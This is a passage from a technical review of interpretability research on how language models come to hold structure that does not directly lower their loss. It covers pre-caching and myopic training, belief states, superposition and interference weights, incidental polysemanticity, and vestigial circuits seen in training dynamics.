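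The ordinary network learned to compute the sines even with p = 0.01. At that setting, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a particular sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So a feature can go unused nine times out of ten and still lower the loss on average. Someone who checked a few random positions would probably conclude it was useless.

Ordinary text seems to require much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch. The loss was 3.28 nats with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text.

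Pre-caching also did little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another network that read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but only had to predict its own next token. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. If preparing for later tokens had made the ordinary model much worse at predicting the next one, the gap should have been larger.

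The measured benefit of pre-caching grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. But these models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began, so the benefit may have grown partly because a large model's existing circuits are hard to change in a short run.

In four-layer models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues measured a loss of 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap about six times as large as in GPT-2. They conclude that the task requires pre-caching.

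Some of the difference may come from how the two groups blocked the gradient. An attention head computes a key for each position, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the information the position passes on. In Wu and colleagues' version, the loss at later positions still trains the weights that produce keys and values from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, so the loss at later positions does not train those weights. This makes attention itself harder to learn, so the gap of 0.76 nats probably overstates the benefit of features computed for later use.

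Even in this stricter version, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones, and direct learning influenced these syntactic features more than pre-caching did in every layer. These features help predict the next word, so finding them with a probe does not show that a model learned more than its task required. The exception among the features tested was how far into the original story a token came, which pre-caching influenced more than direct learning did in the middle layers.

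### Pre-cached features in a large model

Retraining a large model to measure influence is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. They removed one feature at a position i and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If d_j is the change in the prediction of token j, the ratio is

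Q = (d_{i+2} + d_{i+3} + …)/d_{i+1}.

A high Q means the feature mainly affects later predictions, and a low Q means it mainly affects the next one. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, and a feature for class and method definitions in computer code had the highest Q. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. The standard deviation of the logarithm of Q was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest.

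Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence only for weights close to those of the finished model, so it cannot show why a feature first appeared. A feature that now helps mainly with later tokens may have formed because it helped with the next one. The ratio also leaves out circuit sharing, and its derivation assumes that the model predicts the data perfectly.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether future tokens are predictable because of pre-cached features. They trained linear maps from Gemma's activations to tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, a feature's Q was negatively correlated with its contribution to the maps' predictions. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

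The result is evidence against pre-caching as the main source of look-ahead in this model. It is weaker evidence about how much pre-caching occurs, because a feature can help with later predictions without identifying any particular token. For example, a feature that indicates the text is inside a function definition could improve many later predictions but help little in guessing the token five positions ahead.

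### Histories that differ only later

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason why a model might track more than the odds of the next token. Two histories can have the same odds for the next token but different odds for later tokens.

Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and a predictor starts at an unknown point and sees either 01 or 10. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the two cases then lead to different predictions. After 010, the next symbol must be 0, because the source has just produced its random bit and is starting the cycle again. After 100, it must be 1. A predictor that had kept only the next-symbol odds after two symbols could not tell these cases apart.

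What the predictor should keep is its belief state, the probability of each hidden state of the source given the symbols so far. In the example, the hidden state is which of the three symbols comes next. After 01, the random bit is certain to be next. After 10, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. When a new symbol x arrives, the belief state η changes by Bayes' rule to

η′ = ηT(x)/(ηT(x)·1),

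where T(x) contains the probability that each hidden state produces x and moves to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which have the same next-token odds. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief states, and the distances between the recovered states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences in next-token odds explained the distances between the recovered states with an R² of only 0.31.

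The map recovered the belief states only when it used the activations of all layers together. The last layer alone did not represent them well, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next-token probabilities.

Later experiments found belief states in more complicated settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a transformer represented its beliefs about both parts of a source made of two processes that affect each other, with an R² of at least 0.992. But a close fit is evidence of features that are useless for predicting the next token only if some different belief states give the same next-token odds. In another of Shai and colleagues' experiments, which produced a fractal pattern, the belief states and the next-token odds were closely related, so the pattern does not show that the model tracked anything beyond those odds.

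The argument is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and pass on only a fixed-size summary. A recurrent network that discards the difference between 01 and 10 can never recover it, whereas a transformer can look at the earlier symbols again. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can predict the next token perfectly without its final activations forming a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention removes the pressure to summarize the past at every position. Its theoretical guarantee of belief states applies only to transformers trained to predict their own next activations as well as the next token.

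Belief states explain why some information is worth having, but not why a transformer stores it before it becomes useful. Pre-caching and circuit sharing could both produce gradients that favor storing it early. Repeating Shai and colleagues' experiment with myopic and untied training would show how much each contributes.

### Planned words and rhymes

Some features that seem to concern later words also help predict the next token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually continued with "an", and its features for "accountant" were already active. Removing these features made the model less likely to choose "an". An optimal predictor needs to know something about the coming noun to choose between "a" and "an".

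Removing the features for the coming noun had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because the model predicts "a" by default. A test using only those sentences would have wrongly suggested that the features were useless.

Models can encode information about a rhyme several tokens before they write it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to write the second line of a rhyming couplet and examined the newline token between the lines. The rhyming word came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a linear probe at the newline could predict the rhyme well. In general text, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on token frequencies.

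To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the newline with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then ended in the other rhyme, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they were using the rhyme information at that word instead.

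The rhyme at the newline is a pre-cached feature in Gemma and probably a by-product in the other two models. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may pick up the rhyme by attending to the last word, without anything using it later. The evidence for this comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the newline copy could instead be a backup that the models would use if they could not attend to the last word.

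## Side effects of packing many features into few dimensions

Like circuit sharing, superposition produces structure as a side effect. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, and the overlap connects unrelated features.

### Why superposition pays when features are rare

Suppose a network has to store two features in a single number and recover both later. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores only the first feature and always answers 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store the first feature minus the second, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p².

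With p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 if the network stores only one feature and 0.0002 if the two features share the number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing is better for any p below one half. The limit drops to one third if the network guesses the average, p, for the feature it doesn't store.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small trained networks find such solutions. Their network compresses a list of feature values x and reconstructs it as

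x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where each column of W is one feature's direction and b is a list of biases. In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, it gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by putting two features in opposite directions along the same line.

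When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it also seem slightly active, an effect called interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, so features represented in opposite directions cause no error unless both are active at once, which seldom happens if they are rare. Without the ReLU, representing more features than dimensions never lowered the loss. From these results, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that real networks approximate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

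### Connections that training cannot set separately

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Consider a one-layer language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each token has a direct connection to every possible next token, which raises or lowers that token's score. The strength of the connection from token i to token j is

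C(i, j) = e(i)·u(j),

where e(i) is the input vector of token i and u(j) is the output vector of token j. There are 16.8 million such connections, but only about 2.1 million numbers in the vectors that determine them. Training adjusts the vectors, so it can't change one connection without changing others.

For example, three features might share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, when each should connect only to its own output. If the output vectors point the same way as the features, each feature has a connection of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to the other two. Turning the second output vector 30 degrees toward feature 1 removes its connection from that feature. But its connection from feature 3 strengthens from −0.5 to −0.87, and its useful connection from feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.87.

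Random unit directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√256, or about 0.06, and careful placement barely reduces this. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the total squared overlap of d unit directions in m dimensions, so 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.0605. The largest of a token's 4,096 overlaps would be about 0.2 by chance alone, so a large connection can be an accident.

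The gradient does push against a harmful connection, unlike a neutral structure that lies along a flat direction. But training can stop before the connection is gone. Leaving out the token's effects through other parts of the model, the gradient for its input vector is

Σ g(i, j) u(j), summed over all output tokens j,

where g(i, j) is the rate at which the loss rises with the connection from i to j. Training stops changing the vector when this sum is zero. Since the sum has 4,096 terms in only 256 dimensions, the terms can cancel even if none of them is zero. A fully trained model can therefore keep connections that it would be better off without.

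These irrelevant or harmful connections are called interference weights. They contradict the second premise because they are a side effect of the shared vectors, which are what lowers the loss.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference weights in a trained one-layer model with about 2.9 million weights. They left out normalization layers so that every path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices. They also used a tool called a transcoder to replace the neurons that process each position separately with 4,096 more interpretable features. There are about 331 million effective connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, more than 100 times the number of weights.

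They scored the connections in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they ablate that single connection, so a negative value means the connection is harmful.

For a direct connection of strength w from the current token to a possible next token, let p be the probability the model gives that next token. The connection's effectiveness at that position is about

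½w²p(1 − p).

If some other token comes next, removing the connection changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))),

and if the predicted token does come next, the change is larger by w. Averaging over the text gives the connection's scores.

Suppose a connection from the current token adds 2 to the logit of a token that never comes next. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.001, removing the connection lowers the loss by only 0.0009 nats at each position where the current token occurs. If the predicted token has a probability of 0.3 and does come next, removing a connection of the same strength raises the loss by 1.7 nats at that position. A strong connection to a wrong token can therefore do almost no harm if the rest of the model keeps that token improbable.

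Turner and colleagues found a connection like this from the token "IN". Their model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can therefore only raise the loss. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions". The most effective connections are to plausible capital-letter endings, with "T" first and "E" second.

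A connection's raw strength is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its strongest connections to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But the strongest connections for a feature that responds to the ends of French words were to Arabic script, and these were ineffective or harmful.

### How much of the model is interference

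To see how the two scores are related, Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens of text to measure the helpfulness of 1,111 connections across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective connections had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. We would expect this from training, since the gradient is larger for connections that change the predictions more.

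They then removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Connections removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

These removals were made in the expanded copy of the model, where each connection is a separate number. No change to the original weights would remove just one connection, so the result doesn't show that developers could discard 70% of the model. When only 1% of the connections remained, about as many as the original model has weights, the loss was much higher.

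In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% raised it, although many of the helpful and harmful estimates were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The total harm was about 8% of the total benefit. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all connections account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% account for 99% of it.

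These shares depend on how one divides the model into features. Some of the transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and a better set might need fewer connections. The "IN" example avoids this problem because it runs directly from one token to another.

Larger models also show signs of interference. Turner and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They had earlier suggested that these connections were interference weights, without measuring their effect on the loss.

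### Unfinished training as an alternative explanation

Some of the interference in the small model may remain because training ended too early. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens in a single pass. The loss fell from 8.93 to about 3.33 nats and was still falling when they stopped. More training might have shrunk the connection from "IN" to "utions". Weight decay, which they did not use, might also have weakened some of the useless connections.

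Experiments on simpler networks suggest that more training would not remove all interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. In two networks with different random seeds, the useful connections were all clearly positive, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful connections matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

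A result from Olah and colleagues also partly supports the objection. They looked for and found a toy network that resembled real models more closely, with useful and interfering connections of similar sizes, but the resemblance did not last when they trained it to completion. The exact mixture of connections in Turner and colleagues' model may therefore be typical of a network that has not finished training. Scoring the same connections at several checkpoints of a longer run would show how much of the mixture lasts.

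The missing weight decay is harder to assess, because decay shrinks whole token vectors rather than individual connections. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied the strength of weight decay in toy networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With weak decay, the networks represented nearly all the features in overlapping directions, but with strong decay they represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. Strong decay thus reduced interference mainly by reducing the number of features represented, which is itself a drawback.

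Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of open language models. Developers usually train such models with weight decay, so decay at ordinary strengths does not seem to prevent superposition. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks with strong superposition, the loss from overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions would roughly halve this loss.

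### Overlap that helps

Some overlap is useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occurred together got similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, which researchers have also observed in language models.

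Weight decay encourages a network to represent the main patterns of co-occurrence among features instead of keeping every feature distinct. Keeping d features distinct and using the ReLU to remove interference takes a total squared weight of about d, while representing only the m main patterns takes about m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second solution needs about a tenth of the squared weight. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

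A large overlap between two features' directions is weak evidence of harmful interference, because the overlap may help if the features tend to occur together and may not matter if they never do. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this and is zero for two features that are never active together, however much their directions overlap.

### Shared neurons despite ample room

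Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is the usual explanation, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) identifies another cause, called incidental polysemanticity, which can occur even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Two features may by chance start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections.

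A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process in a network with n features and at least as many neurons. The network learns to reproduce its input, which always contains exactly one active feature. It uses the same weights to encode a feature and to read it back, and a penalty of strength λ on the activations favours using few neurons per feature. If W is a feature's list of weights to the neurons, the size of each nonzero weight w changes at a rate of roughly

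(1 − ‖W‖²)|w| − λ,

as long as interference from other features is small. The first term, which comes from the benefit of representing the feature, is larger for larger weights. The penalty is the same for all of them. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W‖²) therefore grow, and weights below it shrink.

For example, if λ is 0.001 and 1 − ‖W‖² is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.15 then grows at a rate of 0.0005, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. As the feature's total weight approaches 1, the threshold rises, and more weights fall below it and shrink to zero until only one is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

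With m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this gives 32,640/1,024, or about 32, collisions in which two features share a neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them soon loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both features can keep the neuron. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves about 16 shared neurons.

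The report's own approximation, n²/(4m), also gives 16 for this case. Its experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed the formula. The table gives the formula's predictions for several widths, and the last width is outside the tested range.

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
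| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent features from sharing neurons by accident. A network doesn't need superposition once it has as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing remains likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

A shared neuron is useful because deleting it would remove both features, but the sharing itself brings no benefit. In this network, a solution with separate neurons has exactly the same loss, but the activation penalty makes it harder to reach. While a feature moves from one neuron to another, it has to use both, and the sum of its weights' absolute values rises from 1 to as much as 1.41 before falling back to 1. Without the penalty, the move would not change the loss, so training would still have no reason to make it.

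This kind of activation penalty, called an L1 penalty, is uncommon in large models. But Lecomte and colleagues found that random noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

### Features that occur together

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If two features with opposite weights on the same neuron are both active, they cancel out, and the network reproduces neither. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred independently, perhaps to zero if they were common enough and training lasted long enough.

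The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected competition between neurons to decide the outcome in most cases, and agreed that someone should test how the effect changes with how often features occur together.

Each position is plausible for some features. If two features occur together in a fraction q of inputs, making them share a neuron adds about 2q to the expected squared error. This is negligible for two obscure topics that almost never appear together, but for two common grammatical features it would create steady pressure to separate them. Incidental sharing should therefore be most common among rare features, which superposition also affects most.

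### Neurons that respond to a word, not two concepts

Some neurons that seem to mix concepts may just respond to a word with several meanings. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank looks polysemantic if one counts meanings, but it may represent only the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion weights. The study used 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared neurons' activations in pairs of sentences that contained either the same word with different meanings or different words with the same meaning.

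In all nine models, activations were more similar when sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. In GPT-2, the relative influence of the word fell with layer depth, as one would expect if the model works out the meaning gradually.

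Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to this set of ambiguous words. For neurons that the scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. Every word in the test was ambiguous, so this figure does not apply to text in general. When they corrected the scores for neurons that detect particular words, 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, which they consider a conservative estimate. The result suggests that word form inflates measures of superposition but accounts for only part of the observed mixing.

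Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features, but between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features active for the ambiguous words tested did not distinguish the words' meanings. Quadrupling the number of features in the autoencoder made almost no difference, so a shortage of features does not seem to be the cause.

A neuron can respond to two features whose directions don't overlap. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with a different neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether the features can be recovered, rather than by what individual neurons respond to.

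### Separating a necessary cost from an accident

A network with more features than dimensions could avoid interference at the same width only by dropping features, which would raise the loss. Incidental polysemanticity, however, arises by chance from the starting weights, and the same network could have reached an equally low loss without it. Ablating the finished network can't distinguish the two, because both produce unhelpful connections between useful features.

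Retraining from another random seed only partly helps identify which overlaps between features are accidental. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the arrangement of features in networks trained from ten seeds. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between arrangements averaged 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when they were all correlated with one another. The data can thus largely determine which features overlap, but otherwise the starting weights have more influence. Some overlap was unavoidable in both cases because 90 directions cannot all be orthogonal in 30 dimensions, but a pair that overlaps under only one seed may still be an accident.

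A better test of whether features need to share neurons is to hold the network's width fixed and look for an equally good network with less sharing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) did this in toy models by changing which solution training reached. Their networks became less polysemantic without any increase in the loss, so at least some of the original sharing was unnecessary. If every attempt to reduce sharing raised the loss, that would be evidence that the sharing was necessary, although a better training method might still reduce it without raising the loss.

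Researchers could also test whether sharing an individual neuron between two features raises the loss. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a little longer. Each copy might then take over one of the two features. The paper proposes this as a way to remove accidental sharing, but researchers could use it to measure the effect on the loss. If the features separated and the loss stayed the same, sharing the neuron had not raised the loss. If the loss fell, the lack of a separate neuron had been keeping it higher. Researchers would then need a further test at the original width to see whether the network could have reached the lower loss without the extra neuron.

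Large language models often have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so most of their token vectors have to overlap with others. This counting argument does not work for the neurons inside a model, because nobody knows how many features the model represents.

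## Structures that were useful earlier in training

Some structures that don't lower the loss may be vestigial, meaning that they lowered it earlier in training. Gradient descent doesn't remove neutral structure and weight decay removes it slowly, so vestigial structures should be common in networks whose circuits change late in training. Identifying them is hard because it requires evidence from at least two points in training.

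### What each label requires

In a finished network, a vestigial structure can look exactly like one that was never useful, such as a hitchhiking feature. We can tell them apart only by examining earlier checkpoints. A reused structure has lost its first role but gained another, so it still lowers the loss.

| Structure | Lowered the loss earlier | Lowers the loss now | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
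| Vestigial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reused | Yes | Yes, in a new role | Yes |
| Faded | Yes | No | No |
| Never useful | No | No | Yes |

A structure is a scaffold if the network needed it only for learning. A scaffold may disappear or remain, and one that remains may also be vestigial. A vestigial structure was not necessarily a scaffold, because the network might have ended up just as good if the structure had never formed. To identify a scaffold, researchers have to block the structure during training and compare the finished network with one trained normally.

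Researchers can test whether a structure was useful earlier in training by ablating it at an earlier checkpoint and seeing whether the loss rises. Finding the structure there with a probe is not enough, because a network can represent something before its outputs reflect it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". Applying the output weights from the end of training to the same final-layer activations makes "are" more likely. In small models trained with different learning rates for the output weights, a higher rate closed the gap between activations and outputs sooner and hardly changed the final loss. The step at which a behaviour appears is therefore not a reliable guide to when the structure behind it formed.

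It is hard to show that a structure no longer helps, because later components may have adapted to it. Suppose a score should be 0, an old component adds 1 to it, and a newer component subtracts 1. If the loss is half the squared score, deleting either component raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, but deleting both leaves it at 0. Deleting only the old component would therefore make it look useful. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility and compares such a structure to the human tailbone.

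If a structure has no effect on the output, it may have vanished, or it may still be there but the rest of the network does not use it. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as the structure's weights, its attention pattern or a probe.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In some small transformers, it appears early in training and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to the parts of the model that produced it.

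In this experiment, transformers with two layers of attention heads are trained to label handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters with their labels and then a third character, the query, which the network has to label. One of the first two characters always belongs to the same class as the query, and each of the 12,800 classes keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore either copy the matching character's label or memorize each class's label.

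Singh and colleagues tested whether a network was learning from context or relying on memory by swapping the two labels in a sequence. A network that learns from context gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the original. Early in training, in-context learning dominated. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and after that memory dominated. But the final strategy still needed the context, since the network did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence. It had learned to choose, from the labels in the sequence, the one it had memorized for the query.

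In-context learning and the strategy that follows it use the same second-layer heads, which find the right label and copy it to the output. During in-context learning, the first-layer heads attend to the previous position, which links each label to the character before it. Later they attend to their own position instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When the researchers held the first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, the networks' behaviour stopped changing. The second-layer heads are thus reused and the first layer's original role has faded, so neither is vestigial.

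The finished network depends on its first layer in a way the task does not require. Blocking the first layer's contribution to the values in the second layer lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing gives 50%, yet a single-layer network can learn the final strategy. The dependence probably comes from how the two-layer circuit developed, so ablation would make the first layer seem more necessary to the task than it is.

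Networks learned the final strategy even from data on which in-context learning was useless, so in-context learning was not a scaffold for it. Instead, learning the final strategy helped networks learn in context. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, training stalled on a long plateau. Training was fast when the network received second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run. Weights from a run in which in-context learning had never been useful also worked, if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

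Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a small model with the loss

(A + μ)B + α‖a ⊗ d‖²,

where

A = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² and B = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖².

Here a, b, c and d are lists of weights, the stars mark their target values, and ⊗ stands for all the products of entries from different lists. A is the error of in-context learning, and B is the error of the final strategy. A reaches zero only when the product of a, b and c matches its target. A and B share b and c, which correspond to the second layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d, which compete for the first layer. Because a has 20 entries and d has 160, a grows before d. But if μ is positive, the first term can reach zero only when B does, so d eventually grows and a returns to zero.

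If μ is zero, the strategies are equally good and the faster one stays. This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. In the original data, the matching character and the query were different drawings of the same character, which made them harder to match. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. A test with 12-layer transformers gave a similar result.

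The old strategy disappeared because its replacement needed the same heads. Training can therefore overwrite an obsolete structure before weight decay removes it. Vestigial structures are more likely to remain in weights that nothing else needs, because no replacement would overwrite them.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a similar replacement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained networks on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called the task, stay the same within a sequence. Each training run used a fixed set of M tasks.

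A network can estimate the task from the pairs it has seen so far by ridge regression, a standard method that works equally well for new tasks. Or it can memorize the M tasks and average them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−E/2σ²),

where E is the task's total squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. If two tasks have errors of 0.25 and 0.75, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This specialized solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does poorly on others.

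With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the specialized solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. With very few tasks, they went straight to the specialized solution. With 182 or 256, they ended between the two solutions. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

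nL + k ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's loss and k is its complexity. The first term grows faster, so accuracy matters more as n increases. The specialized solution overtakes ridge regression once

(ln n)/n < (L_ridge − L_special)/(k_special − k_ridge).

For example, if the specialized solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a complexity 20 higher, it takes over at about 20,000 examples. If the loss difference is half as large, it takes over at about 43,000. More tasks make the loss difference smaller and the specialized solution more complex, so the switch comes later.

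The complexity measure, called the local learning coefficient, depends on how much the loss rises when the weights move a little. Carroll and colleagues estimate it as

k = nβ(average loss at nearby weights − loss at the trained weights).

They sample the nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where w\* stands for the trained weights, β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ keeps the samples close to w\*.

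If moving a distance s along one direction raises the loss by ½hs², and γ is small enough to ignore, the sampled s has variance 1/(nβh). The loss then rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, so the direction adds ½ to k however steep the curve is, while a flat direction adds nothing. The trade-off therefore does not favor removing a remnant that lies along a flat direction, at least in its two main terms.

The measurements mostly fit the explanation. As the number of tasks M grew, the loss difference shrank, and the estimated complexity of the specialized networks exceeded that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But the estimate unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the specialized solution. The formula also implies that networks should always move from ridge regression to the specialized solution eventually, but with many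 tasks they never did. Carroll and colleagues do not know whether longer training or larger networks would change this. The two main terms also do not account for grokking, where the network moves to a simpler solution.

These results describe the networks' predictions, not the circuits that produced them. The general solution clearly faded from the networks' behaviour, but some of its parts could have survived, with or without a new function.

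### A circuit that keeps shrinking

Circuits also change while the behaviour they produce stays nearly constant. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" during training, after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B chose correctly for 99.0% of sentence pairs after 2,000 training steps and for 94.8% after the full 143,000.

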